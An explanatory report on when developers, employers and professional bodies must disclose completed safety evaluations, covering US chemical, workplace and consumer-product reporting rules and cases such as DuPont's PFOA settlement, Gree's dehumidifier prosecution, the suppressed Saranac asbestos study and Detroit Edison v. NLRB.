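# When completed safety and risk evaluations must be disclosed: duties of developers, employers and professional bodies

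## What counts as a completed evaluation, and who may be owed it

Disclosure rules for safety evaluations determine who may see a test's results besides the organisation that ran or paid for it. Chemical makers, drug companies, building owners, hospitals, nuclear operators, airlines and AI developers all test for danger. Sometimes the law requires them to send the results to a government agency within weeks, and sometimes a worker may ask to read them, but often no outsider has a right to see them.

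A completed evaluation is a finished study, test or assessment of how dangerous a product, a process or an AI model is. Examples include a toxicity study in rats, an engineer's survey of cracked concrete, and a test of whether an AI model will help a user write malicious software. The holder is whoever has the evaluation, whether a developer, an employer, a professional or trade body, an outside evaluator or a public agency. The holder may owe disclosure to four audiences: the regulator, the workers and their unions, the customers (with the certifiers who vouch for a product), and the public.

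### Finished studies, drafts and accidents

Raw data are the measurements an evaluation is based on, such as laboratory worksheets and air samples. A draft is an unfinished evaluation. An accident report describes harm or a spill that has already happened, while an evaluation estimates harm that could happen. Lawmakers attach different duties to each.

*Access to employee exposure and medical records*, a rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lets workers see records of their own exposure. It also covers a statistical study of employees' records once its author has reported it to the employer or stopped working on it. An employer therefore cannot withhold a study for years by calling it a draft. The employer must keep such a study for at least 30 years, but can discard the worksheets behind an air sample after one year if it keeps the results, the method and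 a summary of the rest.

American chemical law can require disclosure earlier, before a study is finished. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, defines a "health and safety study" as any study of any effect of a chemical on health or the environment, including "underlying information", so the raw data count as part of the study. Section 8(e) requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, about information that points to a substantial risk. According to EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, that information need not be complete or definitive, and a draft report or preliminary result can be enough.

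Yet a finished document may fall outside the same section. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers for companies, explains that a firm need not submit a risk assessment itself but should consider sending the exposure data behind it. Computer modelling alone is not reportable either. This duty therefore depends far more on the content of the information than on whether anyone has signed it off.

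EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* sets different deadlines for accidents and study results. The agency asks companies to telephone immediately about an emergency spill and allows them 90 days to report non-emergency contamination and 30 days to report a study result.

The duty to disclose also depends on who holds the evaluation. Section 8(e) binds those who make, import, process or distribute a chemical, so the duty falls on a contract laboratory's client rather than on the laboratory that ran the test. Trade associations may file for their members, and since 1977 unions, universities and private citizens have sent EPA voluntary notices about chemicals they do not sell. A chemical company's employees have their own duty, which they meet by telling a designated supervisor if the company has a proper internal procedure. The company must then tell them whether it passed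 the information on and, if it did not, remind them of their right to go to EPA directly. In AI, a newer kind of holder is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor to whom a company gives access close to that of an employee.

### Where a duty comes from

No general law requires someone who has finished a safety evaluation to publish it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is among the broadest disclosure statutes, but it covers only the chemical trade, and section 8(e) requires companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency, not the public. Its definition of a chemical substance also excludes pesticides, tobacco, nuclear material, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, because other statutes cover them. Which law applies to a rat study of a molecule can therefore depend on what the company sells the molecule for.

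Anyone who claims a right to an evaluation has to find a specific source for that right, such as a statute, licence or permit. For example, a chemical plant that tests its treated wastewater for toxicity reports significant findings to the authority that issued its permit.

Contracts can require more disclosure than statutes do. OSHA's access rule, for example, leaves unions free to bargain for more information than the rule guarantees. EPA also makes binding agreements. Five manufacturers of D4, a siloxane used in personal care products, agreed with the agency to measure it around wastewater treatment plants. They finished in September 2017, and the final report went into a docket.

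A published promise may also create an expectation of disclosure, whether or not it is legally binding. In 1998 EPA, an environmental group and two industry associations launched a voluntary programme to give the public basic hazard data on chemicals produced in high volume, and by June 2007 companies had signed up more than 2,200 chemicals. AI developers make a similar commitment when they promise to publish a system card (sometimes called a model card), which accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. The most closely watched promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which California's law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A professional code binds the members of a profession, such as engineers or doctors, and the professional body decides what happens to a member who breaks it.

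Courts also impose a civil-law duty to warn. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a race weekend in July 2006. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its warning on the dashboard. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of a man who died falling off the back of another Textron car had written to the company asking for a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter's contents on within the company.

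The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise a duty to warn that continues after sale, and let Jenks argue the point at trial. The standard came from section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of product liability law from 1998 on which American courts often draw. A seller owes a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

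- the seller is aware, or ought to be, of a substantial risk that the product will hurt people or damage property;
- the seller can identify the people at risk and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of it;
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This standard requires a seller to give a warning, but the seller can keep the underlying study private, at least until the study has to be produced in a lawsuit.

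### Sending, asking and passing on

The terms of a disclosure duty, whatever its source, must specify what triggers it, whether the holder must send the evaluation or only provide it on request, and whether the recipient may share it.

The event that starts a duty is its trigger. Under section 8(e), the trigger is obtaining the information. Under OSHA's access rule, it is a request. For the hazard sheets that accompany industrial chemicals, the next shipment is one trigger. A regulator's demand can also be a trigger. EPA's *Reporting Health and Safety Data Under TSCA section 8(d)* describes the agency's power to require unpublished studies by rule, whether ongoing or complete. EPA issued such a rule in December 2024 but has since postponed the deadline, and The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that companies now have until May 2027 to comply.

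A sending duty requires the holder to hand over an evaluation unasked, while an access right requires the person who wants to read it to ask. OSHA's *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records* (1980) gave workers, their representatives and the agency itself an access right, which covers employers' own analyses. Workers may copy what they see, and a recognised union counts as their representative for exposure records and analyses without signed authorisation. The right's weakness is that people can request a study only if they suspect it exists.

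Filing an evaluation is also different from publishing it. Filing means giving the evaluation, or a summary of it, to a regulator, which may keep it confidential, while publishing means making it available to anyone. For example, after January 2019 EPA almost entirely stopped posting the substantial-risk notices that companies were still filing. It had posted 481 of them in 2017, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), which also found that EPA staff had trouble accessing the reports. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data* (2021), the agency explained that the employee who updated the database had retired and that no law required the agency to keep it current. Anyone who wanted to see a notice immediately had to visit EPA headquarters in Washington.

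EPA resumed posting the notices on 25 January 2022. EPA (2022) attributed the lapse to limited resources and maintained that the notices had been available inside the agency throughout, which is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account. That November, EPA (2022) released thousands more documents and committed to publishing in near real time. By October 2025, according to EPA, notices without confidentiality claims went to the public ChemView website automatically. The companies had met their duty throughout, but public access to the notices depended on EPA's staffing.

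### The interests on each side

People who breathe a solvent, live in a building or take a medicine usually cannot test it themselves, because they lack the laboratory and the money and often do not know there is anything to test. OSHA justified its access rule by saying that workers and their representatives need the records to improve the detection, treatment and prevention of occupational disease. Companies also benefit from other companies' results. When EPA stopped posting notices, Bloomberg Law found that businesses were among the frustrated users because they relied on the data for their own safety decisions.

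The holder has paid for the work, and a full report may reveal a trade secret, which is information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Redaction, the removal of parts of a document before disclosure, can deal with some of this. Candour is harder to protect, because staff may write fewer frank memos if they expect strangers to read them all. This is one reason for privilege, the legal rule that lets a holder refuse to produce a document even in court. Some reports are also dangerous to disclose, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can teach someone to defeat it.

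A duty to disclose what it knows also gives a company a reason not to find out, since a company that avoids a study with potentially unwelcome results has less to disclose. Section 8(e) applies to information a company has and does not require it to search for more. OSHA does not require a manufacturer to test a chemical before classifying its hazards. EPA has reduced but not removed the incentive by treating a company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position would know, and it can order tests under another section of the act.

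### One study, four audiences

Suppose a firm makes a degreasing solvent, sells it in drums to machine shops and employs forty people to fill the drums. A contract laboratory exposes rats to the vapour for four hours, finds that half of them die at 1,500 parts per million, and delivers its report on 1 March.

The laboratory has no duty to report to EPA. Under EPA's guide to acute inhalation results, if half the animals had died below 200 parts per million, the firm should report without considering exposure. Above 5,000, it would typically have nothing to report. Between those figures, the decision depends on how much of the chemical people are exposed to. With forty staff and many customers breathing the vapour, the firm should file by 31 March.

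On 10 March the union asks for the study. The firm may decline, because OSHA's access rule covers exposure measurements, medical records and analyses that draw on them, and a rat study is none of these. But the rule applies to any substance that has yielded positive evidence of a health hazard in testing known to the employer, so the study's result brings the solvent within the rule if it was not already covered. The union can now ask for the air samples from the filling line, and the firm then has 15 working days to produce them, or to explain the delay and give a date.

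Customers learn of the hazard from the safety data sheet, a standard document that accompanies industrial chemicals. OSHA gives the firm three months from learning of significant new hazard information, here until 1 June, to revise the sheet, and six months to revise the label. J. J. Keller (2025), a compliance publisher, still gave three months as the current deadline for the sheet. Each buyer receives the new sheet, which summarizes the hazard, with its next shipment, and the firm's own staff must be able to consult it on every shift. A machine shop that bought its last drum in February receives nothing unless it asks. The civil-law duty to warn could matter here, because the firm can find that shop in its invoices.

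The firm does not have to publish anything. If it files without a confidentiality claim, EPA's system posts the notice, and a neighbour of the plant can read it. If the rats had survived up to 6,000 parts per million, the firm would probably have filed nothing, and the neighbour would have had no way to learn about the study.

For the solvent maker, the American rules come out as follows.

| Audience | Typical trigger | Typical deadline | Typical exception |
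|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Obtaining information that points to a substantial risk | 30 calendar days | The company knows that EPA already has the information |
| Workers and unions | A request | 15 working days, or a reason for the delay and a date | Studies that use no worker records; manufacturing secrets |
| Customers and certifiers | Learning of a significant new hazard, then the next shipment | Three months to revise the data sheet | Past buyers who neither reorder nor ask |
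| Public | None for the firm; EPA posts what it receives | None in law | Confidential business information |

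## Deciding whether a finding must go to a regulator, and by when

A company that pays for a toxicity study usually sees the result before any regulator does, so it has to decide for itself whether to file. Under section 8(e) of TSCA, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk must "immediately inform" EPA, unless it actually knows that the agency has already been adequately informed. Most of the detail comes from EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), which revised a policy from 1978. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a company can act on its own reading of the statute, but it risks a penalty if a judge prefers EPA's.

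### Whether the finding is new

A company does not have to report what EPA already has. The guidance exempts information that comes entirely from EPA's own studies, other federal agencies' published reports, scientific journals and databases, or American news coverage. A manufacturer that reads about a competitor's rat study in a trade magazine can therefore leave the reporting to the competitor, which has the study and can judge what it means. A talk at a public scientific conference is exempt only if a journal or database covers it within 90 days, EPA co-sponsored the conference, or EPA staff gave the talk.

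Results that only confirm a well-established effect are also exempt, but they must closely match what is already known. EPA compares the route of exposure, the dose, the species, strain and sex of the animals, the time the effect took to appear, and its nature and severity. Even a routine test of the lethal dose may be reportable if it shows harm at lower doses than earlier work did. Contamination is harder to treat as already known, because EPA cannot learn from dioxin in one town's groundwater whether the next town's is contaminated.

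A company that must report a result under another statute that EPA administers, or to a state that runs a federal programme on EPA's behalf, does not have to report it again if it meets the time limit. A report under a state's own law is not enough. A report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a contaminated product is not enough either, because the commission cannot deal with the same chemical's risks in factories or rivers.

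### Whether the risk is substantial

Under EPA's guidance, whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to happen, or whether it already has. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needs before it must report. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and prolonged incapacitation, EPA presumes exposure if the chemical is on the market. For lesser effects, the company must consider how much of the chemical it makes, how people use and dispose of it, and how long it persists. The chemical's economic benefits do not affect the decision.

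EPA's cut-offs for swallowed chemicals follow the same pattern as those for inhaled vapours. If the dose that kills half the rats is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the finding regardless of exposure, and if it is above 500, the company normally doesn't need to report it.

The words "reasonably supports" set a low standard of proof. EPA explained in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that reasonable support for a conclusion is not the same as the conclusion and usually comes before it. The evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical, so a company may ask whether a laboratory ran a study properly, but it should not wait for proof that people are in danger.

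In EPA's examples, an increase in benign tumours is reportable if it is statistically or biologically significant, partly because benign tumours can become malignant. Birth defects in animals are reportable even when the dose also made the mothers ill and their illness might explain the defects. A single human cancer can be enough if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Dizziness among a group of workers might not be enough, but it could become reportable if early experiments also showed that the chemical disrupts the nervous system. Small changes in liver or kidney weight are rarely reportable by themselves, and a company may seek corroboration before reporting a test done on cells in a dish.

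A measurement of exposure can also be reportable, even when nobody is ill. If a chemical is known to have serious toxic effects, EPA wants reports of blood or urine tests that show previously unknown levels of exposure. Levels within the range already recorded in the government's national health survey do not need reporting.

### Who must act, and when the clock starts

A company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. EPA must therefore receive the notice by the 30th calendar day after a result reaches the company's toxicologist, even if the chief executive hears of it a month later.

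In June 2003 EPA extended the reporting limit from 15 working days, about three weeks, to 30 days. Companies supported the change. EPA concluded that the longer period would not stop it from responding in time, and it cited a federal paperwork rule under which agencies should normally allow at least 30 days for a written response. The statute still requires companies to report "immediately", which EPA interprets as within 30 days.

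Individuals can be liable as well as companies. An employee can meet their own duty by telling a designated official, but only if the company has a procedure that specifies what staff must report, to whom and in what form, and warns them of the federal penalties. Without such a procedure, a chemist who tells a manager about a result has not met the duty until EPA receives the information. The officials who run the company's reporting are personally liable with or without a procedure, and the penalties can be criminal as well as civil, so a head of product safety has a personal reason to file even when colleagues would rather wait.

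### From laboratory result to filing

Suppose a firm makes an additive for floor coatings and pays a contract laboratory to expose rats to it for two years. After twelve months the laboratory examines some of the rats, as planned. On Tuesday 3 March 2026 it emails the firm's toxicologist a table marked "preliminary". Nine of the 20 rats on the highest dose have benign liver tumours, compared with one of the 20 unexposed rats. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

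| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The toxicologist reads the table | The 30 days begin |
| 9 March | A literature search finds earlier reports of kidney damage but no tumours | The finding is new |
| 12 March | The toxicologist sends the table to the designated official | The toxicologist's own duty is met, but the firm's is not |
| 18 March | A product manager proposes waiting for a second pathologist, who will report in May | None |
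| 24 March | Fifteen working days have passed | The deadline under the pre-2003 policy |
| 30 March | The firm files | The firm's duty is met |
| 2 April | The 30th day | The last day for EPA to receive the notice |
| 12 May | The second pathologist counts eight tumours instead of nine | The firm has until 11 June to send the new count |

The firm does not have to estimate how many floor layers breathe the additive, because EPA presumes exposure when the finding is tumours. Its notice identifies the chemical, summarizes the tumour findings and gives the source of the data. If the firm wants any of that kept from the public, it has to claim confidentiality when it files. If the second pathologist had found no excess of tumours, the firm could have sent EPA that result too. Filing early would have taken perhaps 50 hours of staff time, EPA's estimate for an average notice.

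### Pesticides and consumer products

If the additive were a pesticide, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) would apply instead. Section 6(a)(2), which does not use the word "substantial", requires a company that has registered a pesticide for sale to send EPA any further factual information about "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that includes harm to people. Under EPA regulations that took effect in 1998, the company must report a new toxicity study if, for example, it shows harm in a different organ, at a lower dose or after a shorter exposure than in the studies EPA already has. EPA decides whether an effect is unreasonable, which depends partly on the pesticide's benefits.

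The usual limit for reporting a pesticide study is also 30 days, but a company has 15 days to report an allegation that a pesticide has killed someone. The pesticide regulations are more specific than section 8(e) about unfinished work. A company has up to 90 days after testing ends to finish analysing a short study, or up to a year if the study lasted more than 90 days, before preliminary results become reportable. This extra time does not apply to serious effects that already appear to come from the pesticide, so the firm with the rat tumours could not rely on it.

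Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act uses the same phrase but sets a much shorter deadline for consumer products. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure whether information is reportable can investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the commission treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so a slow investigation does not extend the deadline. A heater maker that began investigating a possible fire hazard on 3 March 2026 would normally have to report by 18 March, about two weeks before the deadline for the rat tumours.

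Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. Executives in its American business received reports of fires in 2012, but the companies did not tell the commission for months and went on selling the dehumidifiers. They recalled them in September 2013. Gree agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. In 2021 it agreed to pay a total of $91 million to resolve a criminal case, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to report. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury acquitted two of the executives of fraud and conspiracy but convicted them of failing to report, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison. They were the first individuals the US government had prosecuted under the act for failing to report.

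### Waiting for confirmation

Companies more often fail to report a finding because someone judged it too uncertain or not serious enough than because they set out to ignore the duty. By 1991 EPA had seen several enforcement cases in which companies obtained serious results and then discounted them after a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, which sets one worrying study against everything else known about a chemical. Regulators make such assessments too, and they are a reasonable way to decide whether to restrict a chemical. EPA objected to companies making them before filing, because the agency then never saw the worrying study.

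A company can also delay filing by calling a report a draft, although a draft can trigger the duty to file. If drafts did not count, a company could postpone its deadline by not signing the final version. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, the duty can also be triggered by range-finding studies, the small trials that help a laboratory choose doses for the main experiment.

In February 1991 EPA offered companies the Compliance Audit Program, under which they would search their files and submit any studies they should already have reported. Each study would count as a violation, with a penalty of $15,000 if it involved effects in humans and $6,000 if it did not, up to $1 million per company. The fixed penalties mattered because ordinary penalties accrued daily, and companies had told EPA that this discouraged them from searching old files.

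Some companies also complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law. EPA denied this but accepted that its guidance on environmental contamination was unclear. It suspended that guidance in June 1991 and planned a second phase of the audit to cover the issue. After two rounds of proposals, the new guidance differed so much from the old that EPA decided not to apply it to past conduct and dropped the second phase. It closed the programme in May 1996 and announced settlements with all 123 participating companies that October. Several paid the full $1 million, so the failure to file extended beyond a few careless firms.

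### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont was one of the companies that settled in 1996. It had used PFOA, a persistent synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia since 1951. In 1981 DuPont knew of a study by another manufacturer, 3M, in which PFOA killed some newborn rats and caused eye and facial defects in others. That year it also found the chemical in the blood of female workers and of at least one fetus. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company moved women out of the areas where it used PFOA and told them to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant, but DuPont did not tell EPA.

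DuPont had several later chances to report. In the 1980s it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water near the plant, in some homes at levels above its own guideline of one part per billion. In 1997 EPA, acting under the plant's hazardous waste permit, asked for all known toxicological information about PFOA. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the 1981 blood results. EPA received them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing local residents in a lawsuit over their water.

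In a 2003 letter to EPA, *TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements*, DuPont described the blood results as a one-page document covering eight employees and denied that it had to report them. When EPA filed its complaint the next year, DuPont's general counsel told the Los Angeles Times that the case was "about administrative reporting" and not about the safety of its products (*EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*).

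EPA expected DuPont to argue that it had already submitted similar data from animals, and that the 1981 results only confirmed them and did not prove a substantial risk. Under EPA's reading of section 8(e), neither point would be a defence, because the law does not require proof and data from rats are no substitute for data from people. EPA had no human data on whether PFOA passed from mother to fetus until it received Bilott's documents. DuPont's decision to move its female workers also suggests that it took the risk seriously at the time. No judge ruled on the question, because DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability.

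DuPont settled for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million for environmental projects. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). According to EPA (2005), the penalty was the largest the agency had ever obtained in an administrative case under an environmental statute. It was about 3 per cent of the possible maximum, which the Los Angeles Times put at $313 million. It equalled a little over three hours of the company's sales, which were $27 billion the year before.

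EPA explained why it accepted so little in a memorandum to its appeals board, which it later posted online (EPA, 2013). The maximum penalty for the 1981 blood results alone, counted daily from June 1981 to March 2001, was $183.8 million. But EPA would have had to persuade a judge that the missing data directly disrupted its work on the chemical. If it failed, its own penalty policy would divide the sum by 30, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont could also have invoked a five-year limit on civil penalties, which might have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million or barred the claim. No judge had ever awarded EPA the full daily rate for a section 8(e) violation. Given these risks, $10.25 million was a fair result for EPA, though too small to worry a company of DuPont's size.

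The water contamination claim was weaker, partly because EPA had suspended its guidance and then repeatedly amended its audit programme, which gave DuPont a plausible defence. DuPont argued that the programme had waived penalties for unreported contamination, and the judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents.

One of the smaller claims shows how EPA counts days. DuPont received blood results for twelve people living near the plant by 5 August 2004, a month after EPA had filed its first complaint. EPA counted the violation from 5 September, the day after the 30-day reporting period ended, through 14 September, because Bilott sent EPA the results the next day. The suggested penalty under EPA's policy for those ten days was $42,250.

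DuPont settled another case about unreported studies in 2010, but the first case seems to have had more effect on other companies. EPA recorded a significant increase in substantial-risk notices and voluntary submissions after the July 2004 complaint in the first case, more than a year before it knew what DuPont would pay. This suggests that companies had been holding findings they could have sent earlier.

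### The cost of a low threshold

EPA's filing figures offer little support for industry's long-standing objection that a low threshold encourages companies to report everything, leaving regulators to search for real dangers among weak signals. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*. That is a little over 500 a year, including the backlog from the audit programme. From 2022 to 2024 the average was 552 a year, from about 35 filers. EPA estimates that it spends 3,963 hours a year on notices and voluntary submissions, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and that companies spend about $2.8 million.

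EPA uses that staff time to screen every notice quickly, which is much less thorough than a risk assessment. Many notices lead to no regulation, but companies have told EPA that some findings led them to warn workers, change labels or stop making a chemical. The small number of filers could mean that too few companies report. EPA attributes it to large firms doing most of the toxicity testing, which is plausible, but the figures would also omit any firm that tested a chemical and did not report its findings.

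A stronger objection to a low reporting threshold is that companies may file trivial results to protect themselves, and staff may then give less attention to important ones. EPA's lapse in posting notices after 2019 showed that it could struggle with even a few hundred a year. But a higher threshold would exclude important findings. DuPont's 1981 document was one page about eight workers. It was weak evidence by most scientific standards, but it was the only human evidence of its kind, and a rule that required more certainty would have excused DuPont for withholding it.

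Clearer rules would help more than a higher threshold. 3M told EPA that parts of the guidance were confusing or out of date, and EPA agreed to address how companies should report results from newer test methods and what levels of contamination are reportable. EPA has not updated the guidance for more than 20 years, and it planned to publish a new draft for comment in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reports that lawyers also saw EPA's request for comments in spring 2026 as a chance to clear up the ambiguities.

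## Giving assessments to workers and their unions

A substantial-risk notice filed with EPA does not necessarily reach the workers who handle the chemical. Workers and unions in the United States, Britain and the European Union have their own rights to see an employer's evaluations, and most of these rights date from the 1970s or later. Before then, a company could pay for a study, learn that a dust caused disease and keep the result from the people breathing it, as American asbestos companies did.

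### Asbestos and the Saranac Laboratory

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers used in insulation, brake linings and fireproof cloth. Its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancer of the lungs and their lining. In 1930 E. R. A. Merewether, a British factory inspector, reported scarring in about a quarter of 363 asbestos textile workers, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year.

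In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, an American trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson for permission to print something about asbestosis. Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings, and had previously asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject. He sent the letter to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer and executive at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible.

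The next year Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and several other companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in northern New York, a respected centre for research on tuberculosis and dust diseases. Brown set out the terms in a letter to its director, Leroy Gardner, in November 1936, before anyone knew what the experiments would find. The results would belong to the companies, which would decide whether to publish them, how much and in what form, and Gardner would submit any manuscript for their approval.

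In 1943 Gardner outlined results showing lung tumours in nine of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres for more than a year. Gardner thought this was suggestive but not conclusive, because the experiment lacked a proper comparison group and the mice might have been prone to tumours anyway. Gardner sought federal money for a better experiment but did not get it, and died in 1946 without publishing the results.

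The companies then asked the laboratory to finish the report. In November 1948 their representatives met to discuss a draft and agreed that the laboratory should take out the references to cancer and tumours. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis* in a medical journal in January 1951. The article described the scarring but left out the tumours.

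It is hard to know how much harm the deletion did by itself. Doctors had published individual cases of lung cancer in people with asbestosis since 1935. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years, when fewer than one was expected. But an uncertain warning in 1943 would have come 12 years before Doll's paper and might have led someone else to run the experiment Gardner could not fund.

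Workers in the sponsors' factories had no right to the results and no way of knowing about the experiments. Simpson's letters became public only in 1977, through lawsuits. The mouse tumour findings are therefore a good case for testing the rights that workers have gained since.

### Exposure and medical records in the United States

Under OSHA's 1980 access rule, a worker can get a record on request without giving a reason, though the employer may ask for details that help find it, such as when and where the person worked. The 15-working-day limit applies, and the first copy is free. Former employees and people about to move into a job with exposure have the same right. If the employer never measured a worker's own exposure, the worker can see the measurements for colleagues in similar jobs.

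A union that requests exposure records without the worker's authorisation must tell the employer in writing which records it wants and the occupational health need for them. To see a worker's medical records, it needs the worker's signed consent, which lasts at most a year.

Workers can read their own medical records. The company's doctor may suggest a summary instead but cannot insist on it. The employer can refuse direct access only to a diagnosis of a terminal illness or a psychiatric condition, and only if the doctor believes that reading it would harm the worker. The worker can still send a representative, who is free to pass the information on. This right would have mattered at Johns-Manville. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a company doctor in Quebec, reported that the company had not told men that their X-rays showed asbestosis, because they still felt well.

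Employers must also tell exposed staff, when they start work and every year after that, which records exist, where they are and how to see them. This partly makes up for the fact that workers get the records only if they ask. But the annual notice doesn't have to include the results, so a worker may learn that air samples exist without learning that the results were bad.

The employer may refuse some requests, or parts of them. Before handing over a statistical analysis, it must remove names and any details that would identify individuals, and it can withhold the identifiable parts if removal is not feasible. It can also delete secret manufacturing processes and the percentages of chemicals in a mixture, however much a worker needs them, as long as it tells the requester that it has done so.

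The name of a chemical has less protection. An employer can withhold it as a trade secret only if it can support the claim and discloses everything else it has about the chemical's properties and effects. In a medical emergency it must give the name to the treating doctor or nurse immediately. In other cases, a worker, union or health professional can get the name by:

- writing to the employer with a specific health need, such as sampling the air, choosing protective equipment or treating a patient;
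- explaining why information about the chemical's effects and how to control exposure would not be enough;
- describing how they will keep the name confidential, and signing an agreement to do so.

The confidentiality agreement can set damages for a leak, but the employer cannot demand a bond in advance. An employer that refuses to disclose a chemical's name must reply in writing within 30 days, give evidence that the name is a trade secret, and explain how other information could meet the requester's need. The requester can then refer the refusal to OSHA, which can issue a citation if it finds the refusal unjustified.

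This rule would not cover the Saranac mouse study or the solvent maker's rat study. Workers could ask for dust measurements and their own X-rays, but not for the mouse study that showed why those records mattered.

### Hazard analyses at chemical plants

Workers at some chemical plants can see the safety evaluation itself. OSHA requires a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a plant could leak, burn or explode and what would happen if its safeguards failed, for any process that reaches a set quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to give employees and their representatives access to these analyses and to all other information they must develop under it. As worded, that includes accident investigations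 and the compliance audits that employers carry out at least every three years.

Employees also help to write the analysis, so workers are likely to know that it exists. The employer must consult employees and their representatives about it, and the team that carries it out must include at least one employee with experience of the process. The team must update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version for the life of the process.

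Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle here too. The employer must give the people who prepare the analysis all the information they need, including trade secrets, but can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Other workers and their representatives can see trade secrets in the finished analysis under OSHA's general procedures for hazard information.

The rule that creates this right sets no deadline for handing over an analysis, and it does not apply to retail premises, oil and gas drilling or remote sites without permanent staff. It also deals with sudden disasters, so a plant could comply without studying how a dust affects its workers over 20 years.

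### What a union can demand in bargaining

American labour law gives unions a broader right. The National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer to bargain in good faith with the union that represents its staff, and courts have long held that this includes supplying information the union needs to do its job. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the duty, which can cover any kind of study as long as it is relevant to the union's work.

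The main limit comes from a dispute about aptitude tests. Detroit Edison, a Michigan power company, used them to choose the technicians who maintain power plant instruments. In 1971 ten employees at its Monroe plant applied for six of these jobs, and all ten scored too low. The company filled the jobs from outside the group the union represented there, and the union challenged the decision. The company gave the union the studies validating the tests and an outside consultant's report on the whole testing programme, but withheld the questions, the answer sheets and the scores linked to names. It later offered to release the scores of anyone who signed a waiver, and to show the questions and answers to a psychologist of the union's choice. The union accepted neither offer.

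The NLRB ordered Detroit Edison to give the union its test materials and the named scores, with restrictions on their use. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that order, by five votes to four on the test materials and six to three on the named scores. The tests would stop working if employees saw the questions in advance, and the Court doubted that a judge could punish the union for leaking them, because the union had not been a party to the appeals court case enforcing the order. The company had evidence that earlier disclosures of scores had led to the harassment of low scorers, some of whom left, and asking each applicant for consent would have been little burden on the union. Following that ruling, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the Sixth Circuit refused to make the company give the tests directly to the union.

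Detroit Edison had already given the union its completed evaluations of the tests, and the dispute was over the tests themselves. The ruling therefore did not let employers withhold evaluations in general. The same distinction matters to AI developers, whose test questions also lose their value once they leak.

Disputes over union access to safety studies reached the courts after the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union began a national programme in 1977 to help its local branches investigate hazards. Branches at a 3M plant in Minnesota and a Colgate-Palmolive plant in Kansas sent almost identical requests for illness and death statistics, the generic names of all substances used or produced, and the results of the company's studies of employees and of toxic agents, among other things. A different union at a Borden plant in California asked for a list of the materials its members handled.

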